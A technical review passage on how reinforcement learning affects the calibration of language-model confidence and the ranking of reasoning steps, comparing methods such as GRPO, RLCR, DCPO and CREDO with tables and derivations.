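In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of the answer token itself. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 500 questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, once with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and once with GRPO.

| CommonsenseQA | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
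|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 67.5% | 77.0% | 80.5% |
| Accuracy after SFT | 68.6% | 79.1% | 81.3% |
| Accuracy after GRPO | 73.7% | 81.8% | 83.8% |
| ECE before training | 0.299 | 0.210 | 0.168 |
| ECE after SFT | 0.074 | 0.088 | 0.060 |
| ECE after GRPO | 0.244 | 0.170 | 0.148 |

GRPO lowered the ECE a little, mostly because accuracy improved. After GRPO, the 1.7B model's ECE was 0.244, close to the 0.263 it would have if it were always certain. The pattern was the same after training on a content moderation task, and in tests on two held-out datasets.

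The paper's name for the starting point, the "base" model, is misleading. The model is the off-the-shelf Qwen3, which the discussion of limitations treats as instruction-tuned, so it had apparently already been through post-training. Its ECE of 0.299 is far above the 0.04 that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured on MMLU for true Qwen3 base models. The experiment therefore shows that GRPO left existing overconfidence in place, but not whether GRPO would create overconfidence in a calibrated model. Yaldiz and colleagues expect that it would, because GRPO reinforces a correct answer given with probability 0.7 like any other correct answer, but they didn't test this.

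SFT taught the model to give the answer letter immediately, whereas the GRPO model wrote out its reasoning first. This written reasoning, rather than the loss, could explain some or all of the difference in calibration.

### The answer token as a copying step

The next two tests suggest that the reasoning is responsible. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the untrained models and measured the probability of the final answer token in each. On CommonsenseQA, that probability exceeded 0.99 in 97.6% to 99.9% of responses, depending on model size, whether or not the answer was right. GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model samples, and hardly any of these had moderate confidence.

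They then took questions that a model had answered with near certainty and replaced its reasoning with reasoning that had led to a different answer on another question. The model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1 on the answer token. The answer token seems to repeat a conclusion already present in the reasoning.

The probability of an answer, given only the question, is an average over everything the model might write first:

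P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) · P(answer | question, reasoning)

If 40 of 64 chains of reasoning conclude B and the other 24 conclude C, every final token can have a probability above 0.99 while the model's overall probability of answering B is only 0.63. The final token's probability doesn't reflect this uncertainty because the variation is between chains of reasoning. The share of samples that agree is a better measure, but it is also biased after a chain of thought, as the underconfidence of base models on GSM8K showed.

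This matters for steps too. After a model has written "Let's factor the quadratic", it will almost certainly factor next, even if factoring is a poor choice for that problem. A step's probability can indicate how good the step is only if the preceding text hasn't already announced it.

The swapped reasoning came from a different question, so the test shows how closely the answer token follows the text even when the text is irrelevant. The model may still have other information about whether its answer is right, and one way to look for it is to train the model to output it.

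Yaldiz and colleagues removed the answer token from the GRPO update and trained it with cross-entropy instead. The target is probability 1 on the model's answer if it is right, and an even split over all the options if it is wrong. On the 1.7B model, this reduced ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.244 to 0.160 at the same accuracy, but on the 4B model accuracy fell from 81.8% to 79.2%. This target prevents exact calibration. With five options, the loss for an answer that has a 70% chance of being right is lowest at a probability of 0.7 + 0.3/5, or 0.76.

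Rescaling the GRPO models' confidences after training also helped. On content moderation, isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve from confidence to accuracy, reduced the 1.7B model's ECE from 0.122 to 0.048. These fixes brought confidence closer to accuracy, but the paper gives no AUROC, so it is unclear how well the confidences rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

### A reward for calibrated confidence

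Other repairs report both ECE and AUROC, so they say more about what survives RL. In RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), introduced in 2025, the model writes a confidence q after its answer. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, give its reward as

R = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the squared term averages (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

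p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

The model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence q equal to p, the answer's probability of being right, which gives a reward of p². Because p² increases with p, the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, so accuracy and calibration don't conflict at the optimum. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model states a confidence of 0.6, but only 0.20 if it states 1.

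Empirical results on RLCR come mainly from two groups that compared it with their own methods. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes DCPO, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes CREDO. Both groups trained Qwen3-8B on the same collection of math problems. The table gives averages over five math benchmarks for Ma's group and seven for Fan's. In every row except CREDO's, the model writes its confidence as a number.

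| | Ma: accuracy | Ma: ECE | Ma: AUROC | Fan: accuracy | Fan: ECE | Fan: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 | 43.9% | 0.472 | 0.644 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 | 70.6% | 0.199 | 0.775 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 0.753 | 68.2% | 0.159 | 0.831 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | – | 72.2% | 0.217 | 0.848 |
| CREDO | – | – | – | about 75% | 0.103 | 0.933 |

After plain GRPO, the AUROC of stated confidences fell almost to chance in Ma and colleagues' runs but rose well above its starting value in those of Fan's group. Fan's group asked the model to analyse the weak points of its solution before stating a number, which may have made the number more informative. Their GRPO result also varied considerably across three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.062. On programming problems, however, Ma and colleagues found higher AUROC after GRPO on all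 three tests, for example 0.788 instead of 0.659 on one version of LiveCodeBench. These results don't support a general claim that GRPO makes the order of stated confidences less informative. AUROC values from before and after training also cover different sets of answers, since the trained model gets more of them right.

Results for token-based confidence are steadier. Ma and colleagues also scored each response by its token probabilities. By this measure, GRPO reduced ECE from 0.311 to 0.263 and AUROC from 0.776 to 0.749, with AUROC falling on four of the five benchmarks. (These averages are recalculated from the individual benchmarks because the paper's summary column doesn't quite match them.) Confidence therefore became slightly worse at ranking correct responses above incorrect ones, while its values remained far from actual accuracy. The paper defines this confidence as the product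 of all the token probabilities in a response, but its averages of 0.88 before training and 0.98 after are implausibly high for such a product. The calculation probably used an average per token or only part of the response.

RLCR improved ECE and AUROC over plain GRPO in both sets of runs, but its effect on accuracy varied. On AIME24, Ma's group saw accuracy fall from 40.0% to 32.8%, whereas Fan's group found RLCR slightly more accurate than GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model and 3.4 points more accurate on a 1.7-billion-parameter one. Puri and colleagues found RLCR more accurate than plain RLVR on medical diagnosis (55% against 50%) but 2 points less accurate on each of two other tasks.

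Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, report a less favourable RLCR run on Qwen3-8B, in which ECE fell but AUROC didn't improve. Before training, the model stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, even though many of its answers were wrong. Because the policy gradient barely changes the probabilities of rarely sampled tokens, training hardly made these low values more likely. It shifted probability among a few high values, which was enough to bring average confidence closer to average accuracy. The trained model's success rate was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on MATH500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

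The bias from dividing by the standard deviation could also return here when the responses to a problem are all right or all wrong, because the group then shares a single outcome, as in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments.

### Does accuracy conflict with calibration?

Ma and colleagues argue that the trade-off between accuracy and calibration has a mathematical cause. They define a model's confidence on a problem as the average confidence over its possible responses, and assume that correct responses tend to have higher confidence than incorrect ones. They prove that if the model is overconfident, the direction of change that raises accuracy conflicts with the direction that reduces calibration error. Raising accuracy makes the more confident responses more frequent, which increases an average confidence that is already too high.

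The proof holds accuracy fixed while confidence changes, which is doubtful because the step is meant to raise accuracy. Suppose a model solves a problem in half its attempts, with a confidence of 0.9 on the right attempts and 0.8 on the wrong ones. Its average confidence is 0.85, so it is overconfident by 0.35. If training raises its success rate to 60%, its average confidence rises to 0.86, but its overconfidence falls to 0.26. As long as each response keeps its confidence, average confidence rises by the gain in accuracy times the difference in confidence between right and wrong responses. That difference can't exceed 1, so average confidence never rises by more than accuracy does. Overconfidence therefore grows only if training also inflates the confidence of individual responses.

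If a model lowers its average confidence by writing its less confident responses more often, it will be right less often. It can avoid this loss of accuracy by writing the same responses and stating lower confidence after them, as DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization) trains it to do. The reward for correctness affects only the tokens of the reasoning and answer, and a separate reward affects only the tokens of the stated confidence. The target for the stated confidence is a weighted average of whether this response was right and the share of responses in its group that were right.

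When Ma and colleagues kept both rewards but stopped separating them, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258. The separation helped in their runs, even if the proof doesn't explain why. AUROC under full DCPO was 0.861 on MATH-500, 0.914 on AIME24 and 0.951 on AIME25.

Fan's group reproduced the good ranking but not the good calibration. Their ECE was 0.217, slightly worse than plain GRPO's. The form of the reward may contribute, because DCPO penalizes the absolute distance between confidence and target, which favours the most common target over the average. With equal weights and a group of responses that is 70% correct, the target is 0.85 for a right response and 0.35 for a wrong one. A model that can't distinguish right responses from wrong ones minimizes its expected penalty by always stating 0.85. With a squared penalty, it would do best by stating 0.70.

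Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) also found a trade-off in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*. When they varied the weight of RLCR's squared term, lower ECE generally came with lower accuracy. They report that RLCR was worse calibrated than plain GRPO overall, but they measured confidence differently for the two methods. For RLCR they used the number the model wrote, and for GRPO they trained a small network to predict success from the model's hidden state. By that second measure, the GRPO model was underconfident on MATH-500, so whether a model counts as overconfident depends partly on how its confidence is measured.

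### Confidence read from reserved tokens

The strongest evidence that ranking information survives RL comes from changing only how confidence is measured. Before a model writes "0.9", it assigns a probability to each of the ten digits that could follow the decimal point, perhaps 0.5 to 9, 0.3 to 8 and 0.2 to 5. Sampling keeps only one digit. Fan and colleagues instead used the probability-weighted average, which would be 0.79 here.

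| Math, stated confidence | Sampled number: ECE | Weighted average: ECE | Sampled number: AUROC | Weighted average: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.472 | 0.442 | 0.644 | 0.765 |
| GRPO | 0.199 | 0.192 | 0.775 | 0.864 |
| RLCR | 0.159 | 0.163 | 0.831 | 0.852 |
| DCPO | 0.217 | 0.188 | 0.848 | 0.858 |

GRPO's AUROC rose by 0.089 without any change to the models, which put it slightly above that of the two methods that train calibration. Much of the apparent weakness in its ranking came from ties and sampling noise, because the model wrote only a few distinct confidence values. Its ECE hardly changed. Here the order of the confidences was largely intact after GRPO, but their values were wrong.

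CREDO (confidence readout) does away with the written number. Fan and colleagues added two tokens to the vocabulary, one for high and one for low confidence, and defined the confidence as

c = P(high) / (P(high) + P(low))

after the model has written its answer and analysed its own uncertainty. A token's probability is here trained directly to be a chance of success. The loss is the squared distance between c and a target halfway between the response's own correctness and the group's average. Since c is an ordinary function of the model's parameters, the gradient of this loss reaches it directly, with no need to sample numbers and reward them. CREDO also gives more weight to responses whose outcome differs from the predicted confidence, such as confident mistakes.

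The target deliberately pulls confidences toward the problem's average. With eight responses per problem, if the model solves a problem half the time, the ideal readout for a response with a 90% chance of being right is about 0.73. Even so, CREDO had the best ECE and AUROC in the math comparison. On programming, it reached an accuracy of 60.0%, an ECE of 0.064 and an AUROC of 0.850, compared with 58.1%, 0.182 and 0.753 for GRPO with sampled numbers. But DCPO with weighted averages had practically the same AUROC on programming, at 0.849.

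Two variants show how separately order and size can behave. Each figure comes from a single training run on mathematics.

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 |
| CREDO without the squared loss on c | 69.6% | 0.241 | 0.880 |
| GRPO with a separately trained predictor | 70.2% | 0.106 | 0.902 |

Removing the squared loss more than doubled the ECE but mostly preserved the ranking. In the last row, the reward for the model's answers depended only on correctness, and an added component learned to predict whether each response was right, with an AUROC of 0.902. So a model trained only to be right still contains much information about when it is right, even though the probability of its answer token doesn't reflect it. Not every predictor can extract this information. One that Ma and colleagues trained on statistics of a GRPO model's tokens had an average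 AUROC of only 0.575.

### Ranking problems or ranking responses

The high AUROCs in these experiments may only reflect confidence that separates easy problems from hard ones. One variant of DCPO tests this by training confidence toward the group's success rate alone. All the responses to a problem then have the same target, so training does not reward the model for giving them different confidence. This variant's AUROC on MATH-500 was 0.874, slightly higher than the full method's 0.861. The corresponding variant of CREDO reached 0.918 on mathematics, compared with 0.933 for the full version.

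These repairs therefore seem to recover mostly the ordering across questions. The response's own correctness did seem to add something on AIME25, the hardest benchmark, where full DCPO reached 0.951 and the variant only 0.836, but AIME25 has just 30 problems. All of these confidences also describe finished answers, which the model can inspect before giving a number, whereas it assigns a probability to a candidate step before generating any of the later reasoning.

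## Rollouts from single steps compared with the model's probabilities

To test directly whether a model's probabilities rank candidate steps, a researcher has to stop a solution at one point, try each step the model might take next, and count how often each leads to a right answer. The procedure has five stages:

1. Choose a point in a partial solution where several next steps are plausible.
2. Sample many continuations from that point and group those that begin with the same move.
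3. Record the probability that the model gives each candidate step, adding up its wordings.
4. Append each candidate to the partial solution and sample N continuations to the end. The share that reach the correct answer estimates the step's success rate.
5. Compare the probabilities with the success rates at that point, then repeat at many other points.

Making this comparison on the same model before and after RL would show whether training preserves, improves or damages the model's ranking of candidate steps. None of the studies below makes the full comparison. Some measure success rates without recording the policy's probabilities, and others track the probabilities without measuring each step's success rate, so their evidence on trained models is indirect.

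The ranking of steps matters most at the fifth stage, because the probabilities of rival steps often can't equal their success rates. A simple score is the share of pairs in which the more probable step also succeeds more often, where both steps in a pair start from the same point.

### Noise and rarely sampled steps

A success rate estimated from N continuations has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/N), where q is the true rate. At q = 0.5, that is 0.09 with 32 continuations and 0.04 with 128. If two steps have true rates of 0.6 and 0.5, estimates from 32 continuations each will rank them in the wrong order about 21% of the time, and estimates from 128 each about 5%. So even a model whose probabilities ranked every step perfectly would seem to make mistakes when compared with these estimates.

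The step with the highest measured success rate also tends to look better than it is. If four steps all succeed half the time, the highest rate measured from 32 continuations each will average about 0.59. Researchers can avoid this bias by picking the best step with one set of continuations and measuring its success rate with another.

The same noise affects process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution and often learn from rollouts. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a dataset with 16 continuations per partial solution. If the true success rate is 0.5, about one in five estimates from 16 continuations falls below 0.35 or above 0.65. They therefore trained their model on the number of successes, K out of N, instead of making it match the fraction K/N. The model predicts both a success probability and the reliability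 of that prediction. When used to choose the best of 16 solutions to visual reasoning problems, it was 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average than a standard process reward model. Some of this gain may come from the selection rule, which also used the reliability estimates.

RL makes the test require more sampling because the trained model seldom produces the alternatives. If a step has a probability of 0.01, collecting 32 continuations from it by ordinary sampling takes about 3,200 attempts. The practical solution is to write the step into the text and let the model continue. This doesn't bias the result for that exact wording, because a language model's continuation depends only on the text so far. But if the wording came from the base model, the trained model might continue differently than it would from its own phrasing of the same step. Adding up the trained model's probabilities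 for the collected wordings gives only a lower limit on the step's probability.

### Which model finishes the solution

Either the base model or the trained model can write the continuations. If the base model writes them, they show whether RL moved probability toward steps that were already better. Using the trained model instead shows whether its probabilities match its own chances of success.

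The second comparison gets harder as training succeeds. In the earlier example of a fork between expanding, substituting and factoring, the base model succeeded 40% of the time after expanding and 80% after substituting. Ten continuations per step are enough to make that gap twice its standard error. The ideal trained model succeeded 97.3% and 99.5% of the time, and this 2.2-point gap would need about 260 continuations per step to reach twice its standard error. If a test with 32 continuations finds no relation between a trained model's probabilities and its success rates, the reason may be that the model succeeds almost every time, whichever step it takes.

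Hard problems avoid this ceiling, but testing them takes a lot of compute. Sampling 128 continuations for each of five candidates at 100 forks, with two models, requires 128,000 solutions, and reasoning models often write thousands of tokens per solution.

### Success rates along a solution

In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's success rate changes as it writes a chain of thought (CoT). They call the success rate from a partial solution its "potential" and estimate it from 128 continuations by the same model. For six models, they took 128 responses to each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and kept the correct responses, excluding problems the model always solved. The table gives the share of these responses with each feature.

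| | RL-trained for reasoning | Sharp rise | Sharp drop | Late spike | Steady rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | no | 40% | 5% | 20% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | 62% | 9.5% | 14% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 46% | 33% | 6% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | 37% | 40% | 5% | 17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | yes | 55% | 41% | 10% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | 36% | 18% | 0% | 36% |

Even among correct solutions, potential rose steadily in fewer than half. Sharp rises often came when the model completed a difficult step, as when Qwen2.5-7B identified a symmetry between two unknowns. Others followed steps that looked trivial. On one problem, Qwen2.5-1.5B completed most of the difficult-looking steps with little gain in potential, then gained much more from an easy-looking calculation at the end. A person's judgment of which steps matter therefore can't reliably replace rollouts. Late spikes mostly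 came from guesses, so these success rates include lucky answers as well as sound ones.

Bachmann and colleagues report that reasoning models have more erratic potentials and more sharp drops, which they attribute to overthinking. The table supports this only weakly. Llama 3.1 70B, which isn't a reasoning model, had about as many drops as Qwen3-0.6B and more than twice as many as Qwen3-32B. They also didn't compare any model before and after an RL run, so differences between model families could explain the pattern.

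Sharp drops, where the model writes a step that makes failure much more likely, are consistent with the value reading. The potential at any point is the average of the potentials after each possible next step, weighted by the steps' probabilities. If the current potential is 0.6 and one step has a probability of 0.9, the potential after that step must lie between 0.56 and 0.67. A larger change can only follow a less likely step. Even a model with perfectly ordered probabilities would occasionally sample a poor step, and its potential would drop.

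This arithmetic is also why the test must force the model to continue from alternative steps. If the trained model's most probable step has a probability of 0.98, the success rate after that step will almost equal the model's overall success rate before the step is chosen. Only rollouts from the other steps can show whether one of them succeeds more often.

Rising potential along correct solutions isn't good evidence for the value reading either. Bachmann and colleagues prove that the average potential of correct solutions never falls from one token to the next. This is a selection effect, because solutions that took better steps are more likely to be correct. In the earlier fork, the base model's potential is 0.55 before the first step. After that step, it averages 0.61 among correct solutions and 0.47 among wrong ones, while the average over all solutions is still 0.55. Potential would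 rise along correct solutions even if the model chose its steps at random, as long as some steps were better than others.

In another experiment, they sampled several candidate passages at each point, used rollouts to estimate the potential of each, and kept the best. The potential of the resulting solutions rose fairly steadily, whereas that of ordinary solutions to the same AIME 2025 problems stayed flat for long stretches or fell. The model could therefore sample better steps than the ones it usually took. The experiment did not record the candidates' probabilities, so it does not show whether the better steps were also the more likely ones.

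Bachmann and colleagues also gave weaker models the beginning of a stronger model's solution. With as little as 20% of the solution, the weaker models could solve problems they had not solved before. Qwen3-0.6B improved substantially when it continued from partial solutions by GPT-OSS-20B, a model from a different family, so some steps are useful to more than one model.

### A cheaper signal from forced answers

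Full rollouts are too slow for most training runs. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Step Potential Advantage Estimation*, use a shortcut. After each reasoning step, they insert the opening of a final answer and let the model complete it in at most ten tokens, five times. From these short answers they calculate two numbers between 0 and 1. Confidence (Conf) is high when the model's next-token entropy is low, and accuracy (Acc) is the average probability per token that the model gives to the true answer. They combine the two into a Step Potential:

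Φ = 1.5 · Acc · Conf + 0.5 · Acc − Conf

This is 1 when the model puts all its probability on the right answer, −1 when it puts all of it on one wrong answer, and near 0 when it spreads its probability across answers and gives the right one little.

Step Potential measures what the model would answer if it had to stop immediately. Despite the name, it doesn't estimate the step's success rate. A good first step on a long problem might lead to success 90% of the time and still have a Step Potential near zero, because the model can't yet guess the answer. Averaging per token can also produce a high score when the model would probably answer wrong. If the true answer is 540 and the model gives its three digits probabilities of 0.01, 0.99 and 0.99, Acc is 0.66, although the probability of the whole answer is only about 0.01.

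The measure is more useful late in a solution, when it can detect that a model has reached the correct answer and then abandoned it. In one example, a model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, reached the correct answer of 540 after 1,962 tokens, with a Step Potential of 1.0. It then wrote another 4,172 tokens of checks, during which the Step Potential fell to −1.0, and answered 555. Among wrong responses to AIME 2024 from three reasoning models, 4.9% to 16.1% had passed a Step Potential of 0.9 at an earlier step.

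The model in this example was highly confident first in the right answer and later in a wrong one, so its confidence indicated whether it had settled on an answer, not whether the answer was correct. This fits the earlier finding that the probability of an answer token mostly reflects the conclusion of the preceding text. Acc can distinguish the two cases only because it uses the known answer, which isn't available for a new problem.

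Wu and colleagues used Step Potential in training by rewarding steps that raise it and reducing the credit for text written after it passes 0.9. On AIME 2024, this shortened the responses of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model by 25.1% and raised its accuracy by 6.7%. The gain suggests that rewarding only the final answer had left the model choosing steps poorly, particularly when deciding whether to stop or check again.

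### How a final reward credits single steps

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it may seem unable to favor good steps over bad ones. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, show why it can do so on average. With a 0/1 reward, the advantage of the next token is the change it makes to the success rate p:

A = p(after the token) − p(before the token)

With large groups of responses, GRPO's expected update equals the update based on these changes in success rate, divided by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate for the whole problem. Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time, and one possible first step raises this to 80%. Responses with that step get 0.2 more reward on average than responses overall, so GRPO makes the step more probable, even though 20% of those responses are wrong.

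The credit for any one token is very noisy. At a success rate of 60%, the rewards of individual responses have a standard deviation of 0.49. If a first token raises success by one percentage point, about 2,400 responses containing that token are needed to bring the standard error of their average reward down to the size of the effect. Training is therefore much more likely to pick up large differences between steps than small ones.

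Even without noise, the final probabilities wouldn't equal success rates, because each update depends on how much the step helps the policy at that moment. Suppose a step often fails early in training because the model can't yet carry it out, and its probability falls. Later the model learns the necessary technique, and the step succeeds as often as the alternatives. All the advantages are then near zero, so nothing restores the lost probability. A gap between two steps' probabilities may therefore reflect a difference in success rates that has since disappeared.

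Pang and Wang's experiments also suggest that a preference learned on one set of problems may not carry over to harder ones. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reverse functions on strings of digits. Given a function's code and an output, the model must find two inputs that produce that output. It could work backward through the function (derivation) or guess whole inputs and check them (enumeration). On problems like those in training, the model used derivation 85% of the time and reached about 90% accuracy. On three sets of harder problems, it used derivation less than half the time, and accuracy fell to 6% on the hardest set.

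Mixing in functions with only one valid input for each output nearly doubled the use of derivation on the harder problems and made the model much more accurate there. This suggests that the first model was putting too much probability on the worse strategy. But the experiment didn't force that model to use derivation on problems where it would have enumerated, so it might have failed with either strategy. The model trained on the mixture that produced the most derivation also wasn't the most accurate, because it got less practice in finding several solutions. How often a model used the better strategy therefore wasn't a reliable measure of its success, even between closely related models.

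### Success rates as a ratio of probabilities

There is an exact relation between a policy's probabilities and its success rates. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, derive it with Bayes' rule. If p is the success rate, its log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). After a token a, they change by

ln [ P(a | success) / P(a | failure) ]

The numerator is how often the model writes the token at that point in solutions that turn out right, and the denominator is how often it does so in solutions that turn out wrong. The same relation holds for a whole step. Applied to the earlier fork, it gives:

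| | Expand | Substitute | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Probability, given success | 0.436 | 0.436 | 0.127 |
| Probability, given failure | 0.800 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Ratio of the two | 0.55 | 3.27 | 1.91 |
| Success rate | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The ratios, unlike the probabilities, rank the steps correctly. Expanding is common among successes mainly because it is common overall, and it is even more common among failures. A step's probability covers both successes and failures, so it isn't enough to determine the step's success rate.

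Wang and colleagues used rollouts to test PPO's value network (the critic) rather than the policy's probabilities. They estimated success rates at fixed points along each response and checked whether the critic predicted the direction of each change. It was right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint tested and 45.9% at the last. In one response, the model correctly found that sin²x = 0 and then wrongly claimed that x = 0 was the only solution. The estimated success rate fell by 0.992, but the critic predicted a rise of 0.036.

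This example is more favorable to the policy than to its critic. For the success rate to fall by 0.992, the model must have succeeded from the earlier point at least 99.2% of the time. If the estimates are accurate, it makes such an error less than 1% of the time, so it already gave the bad continuation a very low probability. The critic, whose only task was to predict success, missed this.

Noise explains some of the disagreement in direction, but not most of it. A small change can easily have the wrong sign in a finite sample, but in a comparison with a fixed policy, two standard critics got the direction right for about 51% of changes even when the researchers kept only those with a signal-to-noise ratio above 1. The training target is a likely cause. Every partial solution from the same response has the same final outcome as its target, so a critic can reduce its loss considerably by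 recognizing hard problems without learning which step went wrong.

In TPPO, the method Wang and colleagues propose, the critic sums a contribution from each token to get the log-odds of success. This raised directional accuracy to 53.9% in the same comparison. In full training runs, TPPO improved average math scores over PPO by 7.0 points on Qwen3-4B-Base and 8.4 points on Qwen3-8B-Base. A signal only slightly better than chance at each step was apparently enough to improve training, so better scores are weak evidence that a model has accurate step values.

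### Swapping tokens between base and trained models

If RL moves probability toward better steps, the trained model's choices should help even when the base model writes the rest of the solution. *Sparse but Critical* tests this with Qwen2.5-32B and two versions of it trained with RLVR, SimpleRL and DAPO. On the trained models' own responses, the next-token distributions hardly differed from the base model's at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO.

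The researchers then let one model write a solution but used the other model's token wherever the two distributions differed substantially. After a set number of swaps, the first model finished alone. The table shows how many swaps the first model needed on AIME 2024 to roughly match the other model's accuracy.

| Main model | Source of swapped tokens | Tokens changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
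|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

On AIME 2025, an average of 13 tokens from SimpleRL raised the base model's accuracy from 5.3% to more than 14%, slightly above SimpleRL's own 12.7%.

This is good evidence that the changes RL makes to probabilities tend to favor successful solutions. The swapped tokens improved solutions that the base model then completed, so the benefit didn't depend entirely on the trained model's skill at later steps. The base tokens that ruined the trained models' solutions were mostly plausible in context, so a reader judging them one at a time might not have noticed the harm.

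The experiment measures the combined effect of many swaps, so it doesn't show that each one helped. A few could account for most of the gain. The distributions differed most at the beginning of a response and again somewhat toward the end, where some changes concern the format of the answer or when to stop. At a given fork, RL might have promoted the third-best step over the second-best and still raised overall accuracy. The full rollout test would make one swap at a time and sample continuations from both tokens.

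DAPO also departed further from the base model's probabilities than SimpleRL did. At positions where the distributions differed substantially, about 5% of DAPO's first choices had a base probability below 0.01, compared with almost none of SimpleRL's. DAPO's training used a higher clipping limit and no KL penalty, which allow larger changes. A rollout test that took candidates only from the base model's few most likely tokens would miss some steps that DAPO promoted.

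### Probability ratios as scores for steps

The swaps occurred where training had changed the probabilities most. In theory, the size of that change can be used to score a step, because the scaled log ratio of trained to reference probabilities, β ln(π/π_ref), equals the step's advantage when the trained model maximizes reward with a KL penalty.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2024) compares this score with that of a separate value network. Its method, OREO, trains the policy and the value network together on a fixed collection of solutions. The paper calculates the advantage of several possible next steps from the same partial solution in both ways. After the wrong step "Betty now has $50 + $30 = $80" in a grade-school problem, the value network's estimate fell from 0.816 to 0.385, an advantage of −0.431. The probability ratio gave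 a much smaller difference but still favored the correct step. On a harder problem from MATH, only the value network favored the correct step.

These case studies are thin evidence against ratios. A smaller difference doesn't matter if one only needs the order, because multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the order unchanged. The failure on the MATH problem matters more, but one example can't show how often such failures occur. Wang and colleagues also found that searching with the value network, keeping the seven most promising partial solutions at each step, improved accuracy on a set of MATH problems by a relative 17.9% over always taking the most probable token. They take this as a sign that the value network distinguishes right from wrong steps better than the policy does, but a search guided by the ratio would have been a fairer comparison.

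Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran larger experiments on complete responses in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained two kinds of reward model from the same language models, with the same preference data and loss. The explicit kind adds a small output layer that turns the hidden state at the end of a response into a score. The implicit kind uses β ln(π/π_ref) as the score. Ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which a reward model scores the preferred response higher.

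In a controlled test, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. The explicit and implicit models both ranked the original responses perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still had an accuracy of 1, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 0.02. Random scores would have given 0.5, so the implicit models were ranking almost every pair in the wrong order.

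The softmax helps explain how this can happen. Suppose a model answers "Yes" with probability 0.40, "Sure" with 0.30 and "No" with 0.30, and is trained on a preference for "Yes" over "No". The probabilities might become 0.73, 0.20 and 0.07. "Sure" means the same as "Yes" but has lost probability, so its log ratio is ln(0.20/0.30) = −0.41. In this simple case, an unseen way of saying "no" would lose the same proportion and so get the same score. Razin and colleagues prove that ranking accuracy is exactly 0.5 for unseen one-token responses if training changes only the output layer. With longer responses, the effects on individual tokens can add up and reverse the ranking.

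For steps, this is a strong reason to count all the wordings of a move together. A score based on the exact tokens of one sampled step could be low for a good move because of its phrasing. The log ratio for "Yes" and "Sure" combined is ln(0.93/0.70) = +0.28, which has the right sign.

Although implicit models did worse in other tests, they ranked responses about as well as explicit models or better when the training and test data came from different fields, such as general chat and mathematics. They were also slightly better at recognizing Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Their accuracy on new graphs was 0.993, compared with 0.980 for the explicit models, but they didn't generate any correct routes.

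The ratio in that last result can be high even when the trained model's probability is low. If training raises a correct route's probability from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ and lowers those of the wrong routes, the ratio identifies the correct route, but the model will practically never write it. A model's probabilities could therefore contain usable information about which step is best even if the best step is almost never its first choice. Using that information requires the reference model as well as the trained one. The models in these experiments were trained on preference pairs, so the results don't show how well the ratio would rank steps after RLVR.

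### Information in the hidden states

The model calculates the probabilities of its possible next tokens from one hidden state, before it has written any of them. A value network or explicit reward model uses an added output layer to score the step after processing the text that includes it. In the OREO study, Wang and colleagues suggest this difference as a reason for the value network's advantage, because checking that $50 + $30 makes sense in a problem may be easier after the calculation is written.

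The results of Razin and colleagues support the idea that hidden states can carry a more robust signal than token probabilities, at least for paraphrases, but they don't establish this for success rates after RL. PPO's critics give near-random directions despite having access to the hidden states, which shows that the training target matters too. A fair comparison would train a small predictor on rollout success rates and test it against the policy's probabilities at the same forks.

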